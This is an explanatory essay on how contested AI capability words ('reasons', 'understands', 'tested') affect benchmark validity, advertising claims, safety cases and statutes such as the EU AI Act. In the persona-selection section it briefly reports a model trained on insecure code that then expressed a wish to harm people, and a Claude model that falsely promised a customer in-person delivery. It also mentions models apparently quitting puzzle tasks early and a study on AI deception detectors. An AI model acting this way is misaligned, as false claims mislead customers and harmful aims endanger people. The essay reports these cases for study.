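# How contested AI capability words affect safety cases, liability and evaluation standards

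## What capability words are and who uses them

Capability words describe what an AI system can do, or what someone has shown it can do. Common examples are "reasons", "understands", "autonomous" and "tested". They appear in research papers, product pages, statutes and court filings, and readers in those settings attach different meanings to them. The differences matter when a customer relies on the word to choose a product, an official to decide whether a safety rule covers it, or a judge to decide who pays after it fails.

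A company might write on a product page, "Our model reasons through problems and has been rigorously tested." An engineer, a marketer, a court and a safety regulator could all accept this as ordinary English and still disagree about what would make it true.

### Four readings of one sentence

To an engineer, "reasons" describes a way of producing output. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A "reasoning model" writes a long stretch of intermediate text, the "chain of thought", before it gives its final answer. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba all have flagship models with this label. Developers typically train such a model on many worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to encourage long traces.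 *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) puts the idea in one line:

T, A = M(x, C)

The model M takes a prompt x and a context C, and returns intermediate text T and an answer A. Anyone who can see the output can check whether a model does this, but the formula does not require T to be logical or to be how the model reached A. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore separates "reasoning tokens", the symbols the model uses to carry a computation forward, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as a person reads them in English. Reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of what the model did.

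To the same engineer, "tested" usually means somebody ran a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and recorded the score. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), developers mostly report how often the final answer is right, even for benchmarks they describe as measuring "graduate-level reasoning", and accuracy can vary sharply between closely related tasks. Whether such a score measures reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of an ability.

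A marketer reads the sentence as a reason to buy, and the everyday meaning makes the sale, since few customers want extra intermediate text for its own sake. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin the word "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the narrow definition to fall back on. One of their examples is the research paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" but whose title contains the phrase "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Glosslighting does not require an intention to deceive. It can happen because different audiences predictably understand a word differently and institutions reward the more exciting meaning. Their analysis is philosophical, based on chosen examples, and does not measure what buyers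 actually believe.

That belief matters to a court or an advertising regulator, who will ask what a reasonable buyer would take from the sentence. A definition in the company's technical documents is little help if buyers had no reason to know about it. A safety regulator will instead ask whether the sentence puts the company under a duty or shows that the company has met one. A statement about what the model can do may bring it under a rule that covers systems above some level of ability. If a rule requires testing before release, saying the model was "tested" is a claim of compliance.

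Suppose the company ran one public mathematics benchmark on its model and now sells the model as a tax adviser. The engineer can call the sentence true if "rigorously" requires only a careful benchmark run. The marketer can use it in advertising. A buyer may well assume that somebody tested the tax advice, but nobody did. A safety regulator learns nothing from the mathematics score about whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

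### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

People often call all such words "vague", but three different problems hide under that complaint, and they have different remedies.

"Autonomous" is a vague word, meaning that it has borderline cases. A coding agent that works alone for an hour but asks permission before it deletes a file is neither clearly autonomous nor clearly not. More facts about the agent would not settle the question, so someone has to decide where to draw the line. Google, in a description quoted by LaCroix and colleagues, credits AI agents with "a level of autonomy" but does not specify the level.

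An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings. "Reasoning" can mean writing intermediate text or thinking logically towards a conclusion, and a system might do the first without the second. Because these meanings are related, readers are more likely to confuse them than the two meanings of "ball". Writers can easily prevent this confusion by saying which meaning they intend.

A word is contested when its users disagree about which standard of correct use applies. For example, some people say an AI system "understands" a text if it answers questions about the text as well as a person would. Others also require it to apply what it has learned in unfamiliar situations. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) took the stricter view of systems that had outscored people on reading benchmarks, because many of those benchmarks let systems exploit statistical shortcuts. The two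 groups could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a system understands. Better models do not necessarily settle the disagreement, because higher scores satisfy only people who already accept scores as the standard.

One word can have all three problems. Suppose a developer removes the ambiguity in "reasoning" by choosing the logical sense. Højer proposes measuring this by treating the model as a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over what comes next. First, if a transformation t rewords x without changing its logic, the distance between κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) should be at most some small number ε. Second, if a conclusion y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. A system with ε and δ at zero would be perfectly consistent. For any other system, somebody must decide how small ε and δ need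 to be, so the measurement shows where the word is vague but doesn't make it precise.

Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference". He argues that a language model is a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state, and that its training reproduces regularities in data without enforcing logic. But a finite computer running a theorem prover also fits the description of a Markov process, so the first claim alone doesn't show that a language model can't reason. "Inference" also has a history in AI. In *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, Abelson described two separate traditions in AI research of the 1970s, one that claimed the word "reasoning" and another that claimed "inference", and found that dictionaries did little to distinguish the two words.

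### Is "reasoning" essentially contested?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the best-known account of contested words in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which contrasts two remarks about a picture. People who dispute whether a picture is "painted in oils" agree about what the phrase means and can settle the question by examining the paint. People who dispute whether it is "a work of art" may agree about everything on the canvas but disagree about how to use the term properly. "This model writes intermediate text" resembles the remark about oils, while "this model reasons" is closer to the remark about art.

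Gallie illustrates his idea of an essentially contested concept with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs plays the game best. They can support their claims with evidence, but no argument can settle the dispute permanently. Gallie draws seven conditions for essentially contested concepts from this case, and "reasoning" meets some of them more fully than others.

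| Gallie's condition | "Reasoning" in AI |
|---|---|
| The word credits a valued achievement | Yes in everyday and sales use; no as an engineer's label for a type of output |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: sound steps, right answers, success on new problems |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes |
| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, unpredictably | Yes: the word now covers machine-written traces |
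| Users recognise rival uses and defend their own against them | Among researchers, yes; in advertisements, seldom |
| All sides look back to a shared exemplar | Loosely: human reasoning |
| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Uncertain |

Researchers' definitions support the middle rows. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes coherent chains of inference, abstraction, adaptation across domains and the revision of conclusions under new evidence in its definition of reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes drawing conclusions and making decisions, as well as reasoning that depends on physical interaction with the world. *Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes that evaluators check whether the steps are valid and faithfully reflect the process.

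The word "reasoning" fails to fit Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts in two places. Gallie doubted that any purely descriptive concept could meet his conditions, and engineers use "reasoning model" as a purely descriptive term. He also separated essentially contested concepts from scientific hypotheses, which usually meet a "definite or judicial knock-out" in the end. Part of the argument about AI reasoning is scientific in this sense, because experiments can test whether a model's answer changes when somebody rewords a question.

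Gallie also considered that a dispute may be a confusion in which one term covers two concepts, and that separating them would settle it. Much of the dispute over "reasoning model" looks like this, and a developer can settle that part by saying "writes intermediate text before answering". The everyday word "reasoning" still implies praise, and Gallie's account fits it well. No definition will bring everyone to agree on its meaning. A legislature or a court can still fix a meaning for a particular purpose, but the people who lose that argument will go on using the word in their own way.

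### The complaint inside AI research, and the reply

AI researchers were objecting to their field's vocabulary long before chatbots. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the classic complaint in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He criticized AI programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics" because they describe the ability the programmer hopes the part will have. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", assuming what needs to be shown, and is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, a later essay, repeats another of his examples, in which a program that stores the fact "happiness is a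 state of mind" looks much less impressive once "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073".

McDermott did not think the fault was unique to the field, and closed the essay by calling most AI workers responsible people who were aware of the pitfalls. Mitchell extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers named one benchmark "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and after machines beat the human score on it, a headline reported that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to calling intermediate text a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They say the metaphor is not harmless, because it suggests that the text shows users how the model works.

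Defenders of borrowed mental words reply that they are ordinary, useful technical shorthand. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was drafting the fullest early version of this defence, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), in the month that McDermott's essay appeared. In the published text, McCarthy (1979) counts a mental word as legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and as useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even a programmer with the complete program listing may need such words, because the program's current state is usually hard to observe and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A programmer can also find a fault by asking what false belief the program holds, then looking for the code responsible.

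*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies a similar test to language models: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief lets people predict its behaviour. It warns that this can be much harder with a language model than with a person or an animal. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and reverses McDermott's burden of proof, making mental description the default for anything that appears to have a mind until someone gives a reason to withdraw it.

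Recent work offers some evidence that the shorthand predicts well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for the AI developer Anthropic, recommend thinking of an AI assistant as a human-like character that the underlying model simulates. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people. This result is easier to understand if one asks what sort of person would sabotage a customer's program than if one thinks only about code. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was no longer a sign of malice, the wider effect disappeared. These results were already known, so they are weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

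They also report that one of Anthropic's Claude models, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blazer. Thinking of the assistant as a human character helps explain why it wrote that, but is a poor way to predict whether the delivery would arrive. Mental words can help people predict what a system will write and still mislead them about what it can do. A capability word in an advertisement or a safety rule is about what the system can do.

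McCarthy and McDermott agree more than they first appear to, since both require evidence for applying a mental term to a machine. McCarthy adds that such a term has meaning only within an approximate theory of the machine and can be no more precise than that theory. Engineers who share the theory can safely use the term as shorthand, but a buyer or judge who doesn't know the theory has only the everyday meaning to go on.

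### The documents that carry the words

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It evolved from the shorter "model card" and is often the main public record of what "tested" meant for that model.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards, so the wording of the threshold affects when the developer has to act.

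A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. If the argument is that the system lacks some dangerous ability, it depends partly on what the capability word for that ability means.

An advertisement is a message that a seller directs at buyers, and a product page or even a product's name can count as one. People who read an advertisement seldom see the technical definitions of the words in it.

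A legislature can define a word for the purposes of a statute, even if engineers use the word differently. If the statute doesn't define the word, regulators and courts have to decide what it means.

A technical standard is a document that experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or SAE International, an engineering association known for its work on vehicles. Compliance is usually voluntary unless a statute or contract requires it.

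For any capability word, it matters in practice who fixes the meaning and whether they do so before or after harm occurs. A developer can define the word before release and can usually revise the definition later. Legislatures and standards committees also write in advance, but more slowly and for products they may not have seen. A court normally considers the word after somebody has suffered a loss, when the facts are clearer.

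## How a test gives a capability word a measurable meaning

Someone has usually written a test for a capability word long before a legislature or court considers it. The test relies on an operational definition, which states a procedure and the result needed for the word to apply. For one benchmark, "reasons" might mean "gives the right final number for at least 90% of these school mathematics problems". Anyone can check whether a model meets that definition, but people who hear the result may still understand "reasons" in its everyday sense.

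### From a word to a number

Psychologists use "construct" for the ability a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score. Getting from a construct to a useful conclusion takes six steps: name the construct, define it, choose tasks, score them, interpret the score and generalise to a real use. The meaning of the capability word can shift at any step.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark designers handle these choices. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed the pool using keywords and a language model. Twenty-nine experts then read the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems that its designers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning".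 If the designers had called the same problems a test of school arithmetic, readers would probably have drawn a narrower conclusion from the same scores.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, because the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one. Many definitions also cover several abilities. GSM8K's designers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model could raise its "reasoning" score by reading better.

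The choice of tasks narrows the meaning again. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from easily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark that reuses those questions can't measure how well a model performs harder arithmetic. For some capabilities, including some kinds of autonomy, no accepted test exists, so evaluators have to use a proxy evaluation, which tests something related.

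Scoring rules add requirements that the capability word doesn't imply. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a particular format, so a model can solve a problem but lose the point because of formatting. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model scores 90% on 500 questions, chance in the selection of questions alone gives a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points either way, so a rival's 91% is weak evidence that the rival is better. Small gaps are now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 of them highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models well.

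Interpreting a score means inferring an ability from a model's answers to a set of questions. Those questions, or similar ones, may have been in the model's training data. When researchers wrote new problems similar to GSM8K's, scores dropped significantly, which suggests that memorization had raised the original scores. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended construct. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, and object only when people treat the result as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

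The last step is to check whether the conclusion holds outside the test. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The company that sold its model as a tax adviser after testing it on one mathematics benchmark skipped this step. It could still call the model "tested" unless a statute or technical standard defined the word more strictly.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

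### When does a score measure "reasoning"?

Bean and colleagues ask designers for evidence of construct validity, but psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that evidence must show. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the main accounts and applies them to language models.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, on which a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. To show that a test meets this condition for a language model, researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the model that produces reasoning. Researchers have traced mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben, like McCarthy, would keep using capability words in the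 meantime because they are useful.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which researchers judge whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion or use. The conclusions "this model will pass a logic exam" and "this model will fill in tax forms correctly" need different evidence, even if both are drawn from the same score. Freiesleben objects that this account does little to help researchers work out what "reasoning" means.

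Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines a construct by its place in a network of expected relationships with other abilities and with tasks. Freiesleben borrows the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning. If s₁, s₂ and so on are a model's scores on those tasks, its reasoning score is a weighted average:

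R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Researchers then compare scores across many models. R should rise with scores for working memory, which the theory relates to reasoning, and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence, which is separate in the theory.

The weights given to each part of a reasoning test partly determine what "reasoning" means. Suppose model A scores 90 on deduction and 50 on planning, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B counts as the better reasoner, by 72.5 to 70. If deduction counts for 70% of the total, the same scores make A the better reasoner, by 78 to 71.5.

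The expected relationships can also fail to appear. Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the tests are poor or the human theory doesn't fit, and researchers can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. A researcher who instead revises the network changes what "reasoning" means, so two laboratories with different networks can publish "reasoning" scores that measure different things.

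The nomological account suits scientists who are still working out what a construct is. The inferential account is better suited to buyers, regulators and judges, who more often need to know whether a score supports a particular decision. Freiesleben expects that the inferential account will have to supplement the nomological one when people consider the legal and ethical implications of scores.

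Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, rejects the idea of importing a whole theory of human abilities and starts from the scores. Kearns took the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks and looked for a few underlying factors that could explain them. The standard method treats the table of scores B as

B = LF + E

where F holds each model's level on each hidden factor, L holds the strength of each task's dependence on each factor, and E is error. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. It also tracked the models' size, which could explain about 47% of the variation in it. Somebody who named this factor "general reasoning ability" would be measuring, in large part, how big the models were.

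Kearns then built a model in which size influences the factors and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into three that explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion, but a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have caused most of the change. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than the main alternative (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis gives good reason to suspect that "reasoning" scores partly reflect size, but weaker reason to trust its replacement factors.

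### Writing out the moves or writing the program

Many disputes about whether models "really" reason are disputes about operational definitions. The best-known example began in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The study tested the reasoning models of that time on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

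Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less intermediate text, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

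Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote. The reply pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, N pairs of people must cross in a boat that holds k. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a solution always exists if k is at least 4, but for smaller boats only if N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore serve at most five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, and counted every answer as a failure. The error is serious, but it affects only one of the four types of puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles.

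Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit would cut off a full Tower of Hanoi solution at 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, even though a nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is an output someone else posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

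Lawsen also changed the task, asking models for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. In effect, Shojaee and colleagues defined reasoning as carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, while Lawsen defined it as stating the procedure correctly. A person can know a procedure and still make mistakes carrying it out, as someone who knows long division may well do with a thousand-digit number. But a model could also pass Lawsen's test by reproducing the program from memory, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. Buyers should care about Shojaee and colleagues' test if they need software to carry out a thousand steps unaided, and about Lawsen's if they need a program.

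That exchange is out of date, because all of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, along with AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A proof checker rejects a proof if any step fails to follow, so AI systems can now produce long chains of valid steps, and the 2025 collapse did not show a permanent limit on AI. But a proof only has to succeed once, and a mathematician can throw away any number of failed attempts, so a buyer can learn little from it about how often a system will get a routine task right.

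### Does "understanding" require consistency?

There has been a similar dispute about "understanding". In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues began with why exams work for people. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually write a verse that follows it, so an examiner needs to ask only a few questions. A language model may explain the scheme perfectly and then write lines that don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues often found this pattern in the models they tested, using concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They named it after the Potemkin village, a row of fake house fronts. By their definition, a model that can explain a concept but not use it does not understand it.

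More than a year later, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reported a different test. The well-known term "stochastic parrot" describes language models as systems that string together likely words without regard to meaning. To test a strong version of that idea, Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages to four language models, one of them in two modes, without giving examples of the languages in use. Correct answers looked nothing like ordinary text, so a model that only copied common patterns would fail.

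One group of tasks measured how often a model used letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also listed the rare pairs. The third described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The median share of rare pairs in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o was zero with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. Listing the pairs had little effect unless the prompt also told the model to use them.

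A translation task with about 17 rules was much harder. Median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen in its "thinking" mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for the two weakest models. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction. They explicitly do not claim that models reason or understand as people do. They need only a few clear successes to refute the "parrot" view that models never get beyond surface patterns. They also accept that no sharp line separates surface patterns from abstract ones, so someone could still defend a weaker version of that view.

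Both sets of results can be true of the same model. It can follow the meaning of a strange instruction and then misuse a concept it has just explained. People still disagree about whether "understands" requires a model to get it right consistently or only sometimes. Experiments can measure how consistent a model is, but they cannot settle which definition to use.

### What 97% and 86% each support

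Kelly and colleagues at Google designed their exam to measure consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

The same answers yield several different scores. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, its single-try accuracy is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

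C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from the c correct ones. Suppose a model gets three questions in a family right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, so its single-try accuracy is about 96%. For the fourth question, the chance of four correct draws is 5/15, or one in three. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions together, so the whole family also scores one in three. The chance of at least one correct answer in the family is 100%.

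For the five best models, the figures support quite different sentences:

| Result | What had to go right | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 96% to 98% | One answer to one question | "On these questions, a single answer is right about 97 times in 100." |
| 100% | At least one of 16 answers in a family | "The model can solve every kind of problem in this exam at least once." |
| 86% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) | All 16 answers in a family | "For about 86 families in 100, the model is right every time across repeats and variants." |

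An advertiser could truthfully claim "our model solves everyday problems" based on any of these rows. The gap between two products also depends on the row. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer must be right. Part of the larger gap arises because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure. If they had counted refusals as correct, Opus 5.5's score for whole families would be about 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

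If errors were independent, a model with a 3% chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86% because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the study's 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Taking the most common answer from several runs could help only with the questions that a model sometimes got right.

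Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position in an image, account for 73% of the wrong answers. In the mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra got everything right 98.3% of the time. The figures therefore don't support the claim that "AI reasons unreliably". They also don't give an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

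The evidence doesn't support "less reliable than a person" either. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question only once and nobody attempted the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The 90.8% is also inflated, because Kelly and colleagues had already dropped every question that fewer than three in four people solved.

The right figure depends on the consequences of a mistake. A company that wants to automate a routine task needs the model to be right every time, so the 86% is the most relevant figure. Someone checking whether a model could help with an attack has to worry about a single success, so a score for "at least once" matters more.

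## Definitions written by legislatures and technical standards bodies

A legislature that regulates AI has to state which software its law covers, and several have done so using words for mental abilities, such as "infer", "reason" and "judge", without providing a test for any of them. Technical committees also define terms, including "testing" and "validation". In the European Union, a company that follows certain technical standards gains a legal advantage, so the committees' wording can matter as much as the legislators'.

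### "Infers" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules apply only to software that counts as an "AI system". Under Article 3(1), this means a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and adopted in final form that July, divide the definition into seven elements. Most of these elements exclude very little. For example, all software runs on machines, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional.

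The AI Act also sets a low bar for autonomy. A system meets it by producing an output that no human exactly specified, even if a person types in every input, so a spam filter qualifies. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, is much stricter and reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. By that definition, a driverless taxi that takes passengers where they ask to go is only "automated".

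That leaves "infers" to separate AI from other software. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, says that inference "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission's guidelines also quote ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. Both passages explain inference in terms of reasoning but don't define reasoning. A note to the ISO definition allows a premise to be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data, so the definition covers almost any calculation.

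The guidelines are more useful for their examples. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and the Commission applies this to database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. The Commission also excludes a forecast that only repeats last week's average temperature. Methods that learn more from data are harder to place. The Commission accepts that systems for speeding up or approximating established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression", can infer, but excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that many years of use is one indication of this. A method's age is easy to check but doesn't reliably show what the method can do.

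Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission lists search among the logic-based techniques that enable inference, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves using fixed rules. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, even though their rules were also written by hand.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, a standard formula whose weights come from past loans. The AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record keeping, accuracy and human oversight. If the formula does not "infer", the bank has none of these duties under the Act. The bank could point to the paragraph on established methods in the Commission's guidelines. A rejected applicant could reply that the formula learned from data, which Recital 12 lists as a way of enabling inference.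 The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the matter. The question matters less for most software, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has already changed another of the Act's definitions, "safety component", because companies could not tell whether it covered them. Being a safety component of a product can make an AI system high-risk. A system now has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance do not count. The change gives companies a clearer answer, but it also lets a provider's own description of its system help decide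 whether the provider has a duty to meet.

### Human abilities in South Korean, Japanese and US law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines AI as the reproduction of people's intellectual abilities by electronic means, and its examples include perception, judgement, reasoning, learning and the understanding of language, according to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Act separately defines "AI systems", which infer outputs.

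English translations of South Korea's AI Basic Act differ on key terms. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* uses "inference" where IAPP has "reasoning", and *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, uses "decision-making" instead of "judgment". The Korean text uses one word, *churon*, both for the ability that IAPP calls "reasoning" and for what an AI system does when it "infers", so Højer's proposal to replace "reasoning" with "inference" would be hard to apply to the statute.

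The heavier duties depend on another term, "high-impact AI", which legislators defined mainly by listing uses. Loan screening is on the list, so the bank with the regression formula would face a similar question in South Korea, this time about the word "judgment". CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists student assessment and any other area affecting life, safety or basic rights that a presidential decree adds. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reports that companies find such terms too ambiguous to plan around. The problem may spread, since Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* notes that legislators may reuse the act's definitions when they amend other statutes.

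*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, proposes narrowing the definition to systems that use machine learning and infer "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". This would exclude the handwritten expert systems that the EU includes. But "unknown" also has borderline cases, because a developer can print out every parameter of a neural network and still not know what most of them do.

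Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI refers to technology that substitutes for human cognition, reasoning and judgement. The law requires businesses to cooperate with government policy but contains no fines, so a company has little reason to argue that its software does not reason.

The US defence authorization act for 2019 gives five descriptions of AI, and a system needs to fit only one. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks as an example. Engineers build many neural networks, such as those that read postcodes on envelopes, without trying to imitate human thinking, so the example covers systems that the description does not. This mismatch did little harm in the act, which mainly required the Department of Defense to organise its AI work. But a 2020 executive order used the same definition when it required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and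 an official compiling such a list has to decide what "think" covers.

### Training compute in place of a capability word

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, and developers could dispute which benchmarks to compare. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

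For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute C as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the EU's line and about one-eighth of the 10²⁶ at which California's SB 53, which imposes transparency duties on developers, begins to apply. South Korea also uses a compute threshold for some safety duties, although its general definition of AI relies on mental words.

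The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and know which rules will apply. An official can check the figure against records of chips and running time, and neither of them has to decide whether the model reasons.

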